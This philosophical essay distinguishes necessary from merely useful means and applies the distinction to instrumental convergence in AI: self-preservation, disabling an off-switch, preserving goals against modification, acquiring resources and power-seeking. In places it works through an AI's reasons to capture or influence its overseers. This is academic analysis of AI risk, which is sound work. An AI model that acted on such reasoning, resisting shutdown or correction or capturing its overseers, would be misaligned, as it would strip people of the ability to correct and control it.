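Tenenbaum suggests that in such cases the agent's end should become *trying* to get the hire. Lobbying is sufficient for trying, so Patty would satisfy the rule. Brunero has four objections. One is that Patty would say she is aiming at a hire, not an attempt. Another is that if she gets the hire, Tenenbaum would have to deny that her lobbying was part of getting it, although it would be natural to describe it that way.

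The change would also hide conflicts between her ends. If getting a hire automatically put her on the hiring committee, she couldn't coherently aim both to get a hire and to stay off the committee. But she could *try* to get one and still stay off the committee, because the attempt might fail.

The last objection is the most important. Phobic Patty could get her hire by walking to the mathematics building and collecting some paperwork, but she refuses because she has an intense phobia of the building. Like Principled Patty, she lobbies instead. If an agent may replace her end with trying to achieve it merely because she is unwilling to take the sufficient means, then Phobic Patty is as rational as Principled Patty, which Brunero finds unacceptable. Only Principled Patty has good reasons for refusing. But if we have to assess an agent's reasons, we are no longer testing only whether her attitudes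 fit together.

Brunero also argues that Tenenbaum's theory applies too late, because it covers actions and not intentions. The swimmer who never registers may not have done anything to pursue the race. Tenenbaum allows actions to contain gaps, as when someone baking a cake stops to check on the cat, and he treats forming an intention as an early part of the action. But if the swimmer never does anything else towards the race, there is no larger action for the gap to be part of.

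### A small remaining chance

The line between necessary and other means is hard to draw when beliefs are less than certain. Suppose the person who believes that stealing her neighbour's car is the only way to arrive on time refuses to steal it. She still intends to arrive on time, and sets off on her bicycle because she thinks the bicycle has a very small chance of getting her there on time. She is incoherent under a literal reading of the requirement.

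The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Nuñez the view that the agent's intention may be rationally permissible. People can believe something without being certain of it, and when enough is at stake, it can make sense to act on a possibility they believe is false. The encyclopedia suggests a different reply, that perhaps the agent can rationally have the *goal* of arriving on time but not the intention.

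This reply preserves the requirement, but it relies heavily on the difference between a goal and an intention. She will pedal as fast as she can in either case. Predicting her behaviour requires knowing how likely she thinks the bicycle is to succeed and how strongly she objects to stealing.

### Necessity as one end of a scale

In expected-utility theory, these cases do not need separate rules. Let p₁ be the agent's chance of reaching the end with a means, p₀ its best chance without it, V the value of the end and c the disutility of the means. If failure is worth nothing and the alternative has no drawbacks, the agent should take the means when:

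c < (p₁ − p₀) × V

This is the same calculation as for a precaution, and p₀ is zero if the means is necessary. If the delivery is worth 100 and the courier has a 0.9 chance of success with the means, the results are:

| Best chance without the means | Largest disutility worth accepting | Is it coherent to decline the means and keep the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | No, if she believes that she has to intend it now |
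| 0.02 | 88 | Disputed, if she believes it is the only way |
| 0.6 | 30 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | Yes |

The largest acceptable disutility of a means falls gradually as her other options improve. It does not change suddenly where her chance of succeeding without the means is zero, which is where the coherence requirement begins to apply. A means that she could do without 2 per cent of the time is worth almost as much to her as a strictly necessary one.

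The theory also implies that Procrastinate should decline and Dispatch should accept, without our first having to determine whether accepting is necessary. Principled Patty can count as rational under the theory because she considers blackmail worse than losing the hire. Phobic Patty's case is harder. If the fear she would feel in the mathematics building really is worse for her than losing the hire, she should stay away. If she would accept that much distress to hire a logician when thinking calmly, staying away is a mistake. Brunero's verdict that she is irrational fits the second case better.

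But expected utility, which evaluates the agent's options, doesn't completely replace coherence. An agent that maximised it perfectly would have little need for a separate rule about intentions, but real agents have limited attention, so they settle on ends and then work out how to reach them. Way has suggested that it is wasteful to keep an intention without intending the means, because the agent goes on monitoring its progress towards something it won't achieve. On this view, an expected-utility calculation could include the waste that incoherence causes.

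### When a necessary means costs too much

Now suppose the courier's only way across is to charter a boat. The boat is certain to get the parcel delivered, but chartering it has a disutility of 120 and the delivery is worth only 100, so she refuses.

| Account | What it implies about the boat |
|---|---|
| Coherence, wide scope | She may refuse it if she stops intending the delivery |
| Coherence, narrow scope | She must intend to charter it for as long as she intends the delivery and believes the boat is the only way |
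| Ought Necessity | If it is not the case that she ought to charter it, it is not the case that she ought to make the delivery |
| Weak Reasons Necessity | Any reason to make the delivery gives her some reason to charter it, which the cost can outweigh |
| Facilitative principle | She has a reason to charter it only if her reason to make the delivery is undefeated, and the cost can outweigh that reason |
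| Expected utility | She should refuse it, because 100 − 120 = −20 and giving up is worth 0 |

We can also use Ought Necessity in reverse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a college could improve a policy only by killing an old don who blocks every change. Since nobody ought to kill him, it follows that nobody ought to improve the policy. We don't have to conclude that anyone ought to kill the don just because the change would be good.

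All these accounts allow the courier to refuse the boat and give up the delivery, unless she has a duty to make it that outweighs the cost. They disagree about the case where she pays. If she charters the boat and makes the delivery, she is perfectly coherent but ends up 20 worse off than if she had stayed at the depot.

The calculation changes if giving up also has disutility. If failing to deliver carried a penalty of 50, giving up would leave her at −50 and chartering the boat at −20. She should then charter it, although its disutility is still greater than the value of the delivery.

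## Sorting the sub-goals that most goals are said to share

In the cases so far, we knew the agent's end and asked which means it called for. Some researchers who study advanced AI have asked instead whether nearly every agent would have reason to take certain means, whatever its end. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that such means exist.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. As he explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot can't win any games once someone unplugs it, so it will try to prevent that. It will also resist any attempt to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.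 And it will look for money, computing power and better search algorithms.

The standard statement of the claim is in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists five sub-goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return serves most people's ends in a modern society, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

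### Increasing the chances

Bostrom argues that attaining these sub-goals makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His thesis doesn't imply that any of the sub-goals is necessary, but some could be, since an agent has no chance of success without a necessary means and attaining it normally raises that chance.

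The best-known slogan about self-preservation, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", sounds much stronger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worded it this way in slides from 2017. He had made the same point in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), writing that a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead". But in another set of slides from 2017, he said only that it is "hard" to fetch the coffee after you're dead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites the slogan and concludes from it that staying alive is useful for almost any final goal.

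The wording affects what we can infer. If survival were necessary for an end, an agent that knew this could neglect its survival only by giving up the end or being incoherent. If survival is merely useful, we have to ask how much it helps. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument therefore needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. I will compare each sub-goal with a named alternative, as before.

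The removal test gives different results for the same sub-goal in different situations:

| Sub-goal | Necessary if | Merely useful if | Useless if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The end needs the agent's own later action, and nobody else would supply it | Someone else might supply it, but less reliably | The agent's part is finished, or a replacement would do as well |
| Keeping its goal | The end needs the agent's own later action, and the agent would not take it with a different goal | The agent might take it anyway, or someone else might | The agent would do the same things with the new goal |
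| Resources | Every route uses at least that amount | A larger amount improves the agent's prospects | The agent already has all it can use |
| Better cognition | Every route needs an ability that the agent lacks | The agent would sometimes choose better | It would not change what the agent achieves |

### Fetching the coffee

Suppose a robot's goal is for coffee to be on a certain desk by ten o'clock. If the robot stays on, it has a 0.95 chance of success. To test whether its survival is necessary, we imagine the robot gone and ask whether the coffee could still arrive some other way.

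| What happens if the robot goes off | Chance if it stays on | Chance if it goes off | What survival adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else fetches the coffee | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A second robot tries to fetch it | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| A delivery service is already bringing it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A better robot takes over | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.03 |

The robot's survival is necessary only in the first row. In the second row, it is useful but not practically necessary, because the chance of getting the coffee without it is still 84 per cent of the chance with it. In the last row, the robot's survival makes getting the coffee slightly less likely. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a more extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may destroy itself so that the stronger one can take charge.

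The slogan is literally true if the goal is for a particular robot to fetch the coffee, because that robot has to keep working until it has done so. But a designer who wants coffee would presumably be happy for another robot to bring it.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is consistent with all this. He observes that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can, in many scenarios, make achieving it more likely if the agent still exists. He concludes that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents would care about their survival "to some degree". He also notes that software can make exact copies of itself, so preserving one particular copy may not matter much.

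How much an agent's survival helps achieve its goal depends on who else would pursue that goal. According to the wiki, the self-preservation drive arises because a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. That is plausible if the goal is unusual or nobody else is nearly as capable, but less plausible for one instance of an AI system running on a thousand servers, since any of the other 999 instances could finish the task.

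### Survival and the off-switch

In Russell's slides for *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't do so if it is dead, and that it must therefore disable its off-switch. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that the robot will be dead unless it disables the switch.

Disabling the switch is a precaution for survival, which is a means to the coffee. Because the precaution is only useful for survival, it is at most useful for getting the coffee, as with the call to the porter. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that someone will press the switch before the robot gets back, and that disabling it would reduce this to zero. If nobody else would fetch the coffee, disabling the switch raises the chance of coffee by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If the second robot is available, it adds only 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. With coffee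 worth 100, disabling the switch is worth a disutility of up to 9.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, compared with 95 and 15 for survival itself.

Even if someone is certain to press the switch, the robot may be able to finish its errand without disabling it. It could ask for ten more minutes or work faster. If the shutdown is temporary, it could finish after someone turns it back on. Disabling the switch is necessary only if the robot must keep running to achieve its end, the shutdown would otherwise happen too soon, and nothing else would prevent or undo it.

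Tampering with the switch could also backfire. If people who noticed the tampering were likely to unplug the robot at the wall, the robot might have a better chance of surviving by leaving the switch alone.

*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a stronger claim that Russell made in a debate. He described a toy model in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent "will necessarily press that button" as part of the optimal solution.

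"Necessarily" describes the best plan here, not every plan that works. If the human had a 1 per cent chance of intervening and the agent were otherwise certain to succeed, it would get the coffee 99 times in 100 without pressing the button. Pressing it is necessary for the *highest possible* chance of coffee, which is a different end from getting coffee. Pressing is also optimal only because nothing else in the model counts against it. Russell's point is still important because it shows that the button can be worth pressing even for an agent with no survival instinct, but whether an agent will pursue whatever is useful is a separate question.

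Russell also describes a case where being shut down helps an agent achieve its goal. In his *Scientific American* article, he proposes a robot that wants to realise human values but is uncertain what they are. It expects a human to switch it off only to stop it from doing something that conflicts with those values. A working off-switch therefore makes those values more likely to be realised, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

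### Goals that need continued operation

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to show that shutdown interferes with an agent's goal, without relying on any claim about what most goals have in common. Clark defines a *non-trivial* goal as one that the agent can attain only if it keeps operating for some time and its objective stays the same throughout. If a goal needs continued operation, shutting the agent down before that time is up lowers attainment "by entailment".

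On this account, people who can override the agent impose a discount on its goal. If X\* is the expected attainment when nobody ever intervenes, v is the probability of an intervention and L is the average loss when one occurs, then:

expected attainment = X\* − vL

The off-switch calculation has the same form. With v = 0.1, the discount is 0.095 if nobody else would fetch the coffee and 0.015 if the second robot would try.

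Clark's inference is valid, but it follows mostly from the definition. If achieving an end requires the agent to keep operating, then stopping makes the end less likely to be achieved, provided that the agent had some chance of success. Clark acknowledges that the claim, with its conditions attached, is "nearly analytic". He also excludes goals that an agent can complete by delegating them, or by starting an irreversible process that no longer requires the agent. For example, a robot that has already paid a delivery service to bring the coffee can switch off without affecting its goal.

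The entailment also doesn't apply when the second robot is available as a successor, because the coffee then doesn't strictly need the first robot to keep running. Shutdown still lowers the chance of coffee by 0.15, but we have to know how reliable the second robot is to work that out. If the second robot were as good as the first, L would be zero.

Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their goals by copying themselves or building proxy agents, which would make losing any one copy less serious. He adds that each copy would still usually want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. On this view, each copy's survival is usually useful, but achieving the goal requires only that at least one copy survives.

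Clark could fairly reply that people who switch off the first robot may have a reason to stop the second one too. If they switch it off because its battery is overheating, the second robot can still fetch the coffee, and the loss is 0.15. But if they switch it off because they no longer want coffee, they will presumably stop any replacement, and a robot that still has its original end loses the full 0.95. If the two reasons are equally likely, L is 0.55 and the discount is 0.055, almost four times the figure we got by assuming that the second robot would always be free to try. So when we test whether someone else would supply the action, we also have to ask whether people would stop that substitute too.

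Clark's argument also assumes that the agent doesn't expect being overridden to correct its mistakes. If the robot is walking towards the wrong café and its owner stops it to correct the map, the robot is more likely to get the coffee. An agent that expects its overseers to catch enough of its mistakes would prefer that they remain able to intervene, even if it is certain about its goal.

The paper's larger claim is about goals that include human welfare. If an agent's goal is for people to flourish, their existence is part of that goal, so killing them all can't be a means to it. But their power to override the agent isn't part of the goal unless flourishing includes being in control. So the agent could still benefit from influencing its overseers or making itself too useful to switch off.

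Clark argues that the harm to the overseers may be too small to deter an agent from capturing them. Suppose 100 people oversee an agent that serves a million, and everyone's welfare counts equally. Even if capturing the overseers destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.01 per cent, and a slightly larger gain elsewhere would outweigh that. The argument assumes that only the overseers are worse off. If living under an AI that nobody can overrule is bad for everyone, the loss grows with the population and the argument fails, as Clark recognises. Capturing the overseers is at most useful for the agent's end, not necessary, because the agent might reach that end without anyone intervening.

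### Keeping the same goal

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve its present goals because it is more likely to act on them in future if it still has them. This argument applies only to final goals, since an agent will routinely change its sub-goals as it learns more.

Suppose the robot's end is to have coffee on the desk every morning this month, and its owner plans to change its goal to bringing tea. Keeping the coffee goal is necessary if nobody else would bring coffee and the robot would bring it only because of that goal. If the second robot might bring coffee instead, keeping the goal is merely useful. If this is the last morning and the coffee is already on the desk, keeping the goal is useless.

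A changed goal can also lead to the same actions. In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter describes an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. It plans to obtain materials first and then make the paperclips. If killing people wouldn't help it make more paperclips at the second step, it could drop the condition against killing and still do the same thing, which would serve its original goal just as well.

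Keeping a goal unchanged sometimes makes it harder to achieve. Omohundro suggests that a defeated military system would rather be modified in a way that preserved some of its original goals than be destroyed. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its goals so that potential attackers will believe its threats. Bostrom mentions an agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. He adds that an agent might discard part of its goal if storing that part took too many resources relative to the chance of needing it.

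For software agents, Bostrom considers keeping the same goal more fundamental than survival. The original agent isn't necessary if a copy with the same goal can take over, but an agent that survives with a different goal may do nothing for the old one.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

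In an example from the paper, which a critic simplifies in the LessWrong discussion, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops. The argument is that she was never irrational, because on the first day she had the goal and was working towards it, and on the second day, when she took no means to it, she no longer had it.

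The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be unless she kept the goal. Keeping the goal was therefore a necessary means, and she declined to take it.

Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself, because the failure then occurs only after the agent no longer has the goal. The critic answers that this kind of irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it, and Marian fails to take those means while she still has the goal.

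I think the critic is right about Marian. When she decides about the button, she intends the wall to be blue, believes that this will happen only if she intends to press the button now, and doesn't intend to press it. Those are the three conditions for instrumental incoherence, and none refers to what she will want tomorrow. She wouldn't be incoherent in this way if her flatmate might finish the wall, because pressing the button would then be merely useful.

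The paper is right about an agent that simply gives up its goal. If Marian gives up on the blue wall, she is no longer incoherent, just as the courier can refuse the ferry by cancelling the delivery. But an AI system that changes its goal by editing its own code has to choose to make the edit while it still has the old goal. The critic's reply seems to apply to that choice as well.

The dispute is about what rationality requires. Southan agrees that preserving a goal normally makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and says that the argument doesn't predict what an agent will do. Bostrom's claim that preserving a goal raises the chance of achieving it is therefore compatible with the timing problem.

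Whether an agent tries to keep its goal may depend on how it evaluates the future. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal from paperclips to cakes. If the agent wants as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime, it will avoid the change, because it would make fewer paperclips afterward. If it judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then, it doesn't have that reason to avoid the change. It might even prefer to give itself a very easy goal.

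### Some resources and more resources

Omohundro begins his argument about resources by claiming that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible. The first claim is about necessity and the second is about usefulness. They are easy to confuse because both support the sentence "the agent needs resources".

Suppose the coffee robot's chance of success depends on how much charge it has:

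| Units of charge | Chance of coffee | What the last 10 units added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0 |

If every route takes at least 10 units of electricity, then having 10 is necessary. The next 20 are useful, and the last 10 are useless. If coffee is worth 100 and each 10 units has a disutility of 5, the robot should stop at 20. The robot needs 10 units but no particular 10, so its need for electricity doesn't show that it must take yours.

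Many goals have no natural stopping point. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, anything that would add a paperclip is trivially necessary for reaching the maximum. Asking how many paperclips a resource would add is more informative than asking whether it is necessary.

Even a limited goal may not give the agent a reason to stop. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then check again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and no reason to save the resources. The later checks are slightly useful but not necessary, since there could be 32 good paperclips without them.

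Bostrom also describes agents for which acquiring more resources wouldn't be worthwhile. They might lack easy ways to obtain raw materials or turn them into something useful, or competitors might already have taken everything within reach. The wiki gives the example of an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, for which acquiring more would be counterproductive.

### Better cognition

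Almost any task requires some cognitive ability. If the robot can't tell coffee from soup and nobody will help it, it has to learn the difference, but it doesn't have to get better at chess.

Bostrom mainly argues that better reasoning tends to improve decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its goals. The value of a piece of information is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding with it than without it. Suppose only one of two cafés is open, and the robot has time to visit only one but has no idea which is open. Its chance of success is 0.95 / 2 = 0.475. Finding out which café is open would raise this to 0.95. If both were open and equally good, finding this out would be worth nothing, because it couldn't improve the robot's choice.

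The robot may not need to work out the answer itself. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. An agent may also have no reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. If its probabilities don't add up, a bookmaker could exploit it, but that hardly matters if it never bets. His most extreme example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

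Better technology is similar, since an agent has no instrumental reason to develop a tool that it expects never to use. Omohundro argues that an efficiency improvement is attractive because it takes effort once and benefits the agent for the rest of its life. This reason is much stronger for a system that will run for decades than for a robot that only has to fetch one coffee.

Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to be most valuable to an agent that has nearly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence, because it might then be able to shape the whole future. Enhancement may be practically necessary for an end that ambitious, since the agent might have almost no chance of achieving it with its present abilities.

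## Predicting choices when the agent's goal is unknown

To work out how much survival helps the coffee robot, we had to know that it wanted coffee. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can treat the goal as a random draw from all the goals the agent might have, and ask how often each option is best. If one option is best for most of those goals, the observer has some reason to expect the agent to choose it.

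### Two doors

Suppose a robot stands between two doors that will lock behind it. The left door leads only to outcome D. The right door leads to a room where the robot can choose outcome A, B or C. We know nothing about the robot's goal, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the chance of a tie zero.

The robot goes right if the best of A, B and C is better than D. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest utility, and three of them are behind the right door, so the robot goes right with probability 3/4. In general, if there are k outcomes behind one door and m behind the other, the robot chooses the first door with probability k / (k + m).

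This calculation assumes that the robot can pick the outcome itself. If chance picks among A, B and C, the robot has to compare D with their average. When the distribution is symmetric, the robot is then equally likely to prefer either door.

The calculation also assumes that the robot's utilities for A, B and C are independent. If it values all three identically, they count as a single outcome, so the robot is comparing two random draws and the probability that it goes right falls to 1/2. If it values only A and B identically, the probability is 2/3. The probability therefore depends on how many outcomes differ in ways the agent might care about. A robot that only wants coffee on a desk is unlikely to care whether it ends up in a red, green or blue room.

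### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result about agents that move between a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count.

They take any reward function and list its *permutations*, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, on every such list, at least as many permutations favour the first action as the second. This definition doesn't require choosing one distribution over goals.

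Suppose the four outcomes behind the doors have utilities of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. The 10 is behind the right door in 18 of them and behind the left door in 6, so "most" permutations favour going right. The count is the same for any four different numbers. (This sense of "most" is weaker than the ordinary one, because an exact tie also satisfies it.)

In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can go left or right. Each side has two states. The agent can stay permanently in either state on the right, but in only one on the left. Everything it can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, but some of what it can do on the right has no counterpart on the left.

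If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts makes going right better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so at least as many permutations of a reward function favour the right as favour the left. By the theorem, this holds at every discount rate, provided that the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, and that the agent can't reach the states involved in any other way.

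Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can go to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Going right therefore tends both to increase power and to be optimal. But an action can increase power without being optimal for most goals, because very large gains for a few goals can raise the average. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

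The shutdown example concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. For such an agent, only the states where it ends up matter, because rewards on the way have a negligible effect on the average. Suppose it can stay for ever in any of ten rooms, or enter an "off" state that it can never leave. If it values all eleven states differently, "off" is best in one of every eleven ways of assigning those values to the states. In the other ten, the agent has to avoid "off", because entering it would rule out all ten rooms.

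The same reasoning applies to the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score.

The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more broadly, and they conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

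### Weak, strict and absolute convergence

Tarsney uses decision trees instead. A tree contains points where the agent chooses, points where the next step is random, and final outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which is a list of the possible outcomes with their probabilities. We can therefore describe any situation by the set of lotteries available to the agent. The more power an agent has, the larger this set is.

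Tarsney's *random agent* maximises expected utility, chooses at random between options that are tied, and has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is;
- the distribution gives every region of possible utility functions some probability, however small; and
- the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

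The distribution can otherwise take any form. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two situations, one of which ranks higher than the other on some scale, such as power. Tarsney defines three grades of convergence:

- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the other.
- *Strict*: the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation.
- *Absolute*: the agent chooses the higher-ranked situation with probability 1.

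Whether power is a convergent goal depends on what makes one set of lotteries larger than another. Tarsney proves results for four definitions:

| The larger set contains | Highest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the smaller set, and others | Strict |
| The whole smaller set in its interior | Absolute |
| A copy of the smaller set with the outcomes swapped around, and others | Weak |
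| Such a copy in its interior | Strict |

A set is in the interior of another if the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. Whatever the agent wants, it can then do slightly better with the larger set, so it will choose that one, even if doing so carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome.

The third row is only weak, because an extra option may be useless to the agents that would otherwise have gone the other way. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2, outcome 2 a probability of 1/3 and outcome 3 a probability of 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries. The first swaps the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2. The second gives outcome 2 a probability of 2/3 and the other outcomes 1/6 each. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. The second lottery makes going down better only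 for agents that would have gone down anyway, so it doesn't lead any others to go down.

Tarsney also applies the definitions to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, the one that follows from its doing nothing. If it survived, it could presumably still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it would have others too. So survival normally gives it a larger set of lotteries to choose from.

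This assumes that being destroyed has the same consequences as staying on and doing nothing. The assumption fails if a better robot takes over only when the coffee robot is off, because the coffee robot then can't get the lottery it most prefers by staying on.

### Why power can't rank every pair of options

Many pairs of situations are not comparable on any of the four definitions, and Tarsney proves that no definition can fix this. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out or make one more likely. An easily pleased agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1, while a hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0. The last row of the table adds an option that gives the agent almost complete control.

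| Option | Easily pleased | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Give one outcome a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each | 0.99 | 0.97 |

An easily pleased agent prefers the first option to the second, because it only wants to avoid the one bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please prefers the second, because it wants the one good outcome to be as likely as possible. Even if we know nothing about which outcome is the exception, we make opposite predictions depending on which kind of agent we expect.

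A ranking that puts the first option above the second will be wrong when nearly all agents are hard to please, and the reverse ranking will be wrong when nearly all are easily pleased. Ranking them equally doesn't help, because weak convergence would then require agents to be equally likely to choose either. So no ranking of all options, by power or by anything else, can be even weakly convergent across every distribution Tarsney allows.

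Predictions improve when one of the options is close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better than absolute power, because it includes every possible lottery. The option in the last row is nearly as good, since it lets any agent give its favourite outcome a probability of 0.97. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an agent can lose at most 0.03 by choosing it. The agent that is hard to please gains a great deal from this option, but the easily pleased agent still slightly prefers to rule out the bad outcome.

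Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it would mean giving up a great deal. In a world with many competing agents, where none can get close to absolute power and trying is risky, convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

A more capable agent has fewer necessary means, but if it is capable enough to gain near-absolute power, we can predict more reliably that it will prefer that power.

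### Convergence without necessity

Even with absolute convergence, an option can be useful for every goal without being necessary for any of them. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can currently give any one of them a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. A free upgrade would let it give any one of them a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The upgrade extends the set of lotteries in every direction, so a random agent will take it with probability 1. But without the upgrade, the agent could still get its favourite outcome 60 per cent of the time.

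The prediction may also fail if the upgrade itself has some disutility, say 0.1. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 should still take the upgrade, because it gains 0.3 in expected utility before subtracting the disutility. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 should not, because its expected utility is already 0.94 and the upgrade adds only 0.045.

Conversely, a step can be necessary for almost every outcome without being necessary for a particular agent. Suppose a robot in a charging dock could bring about any of 100 outcomes. It has to leave the dock for 99 of them, and the other outcome is staying there.

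If we draw the 100 utilities independently from one continuous distribution, the robot leaves with probability 0.99. But a robot that prefers to stay is also coherent. Leaving isn't a means to its end, so it has no reason to leave, and adding another thousand outcomes that require leaving wouldn't give it one. We could conclude that every coherent agent will leave unless it gives up its end only if leaving were necessary for all 100 outcomes and each agent knew this.

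| What we know about a step | What we can predict if the goal is unknown |
|---|---|
| It is weakly convergent | The agent is at least as likely to take it as not |
| It is strictly convergent | The agent is more likely to take it than not |
| It is absolutely convergent | The agent will take it with probability 1, although it might succeed without it |
| It is necessary for every outcome but one | The agent will take it unless it prefers that outcome |
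| It is necessary for every possible end | A coherent agent that knows this will take it or give up its end |

The first three rows compare the step with a single alternative and assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The comparison must include anything the agent has to give up.

### Gallow's biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses a similar method and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we sample at random. Each possible history of the world has the same average value for Sia across these samples, values above and below that average are equally likely, and how much she values one history is independent of how much she values the others.

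Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action in a one-off decision. If there are n courses of action and she can care about every difference between their consequences, she chooses each one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three options, that probability is at least 25 per cent for each.

This is consistent with the figure of 3/4 for the robot and the two doors, because that figure is about the first step and this result compares complete plans. The plan "go right and choose A" is as likely to be better than D as worse, and the same is true for B and C. But three plans begin with going right and only one begins with going left. A commenter on Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, similarly argued that any two complete plans may be equally likely to be better, even if nearly all the best plans begin by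 improving technology.

One of the three biases Gallow finds is towards acts that *leave less to chance*. An act's expected utility is an average over its possible consequences, so if there are many, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out. If Sia is certain what an act will lead to, its expected utility could easily be very high or very low. The more predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts and normally distributed desires, the probabilities of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

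Another bias is towards *keeping one's desires*. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose the first prize. If she cares only about the prizes, changing her desires can never get her a better result by her current standards. If she also cares about whether her desires change, she compares the one outcome of changing them with the better of the two outcomes available if she keeps them. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

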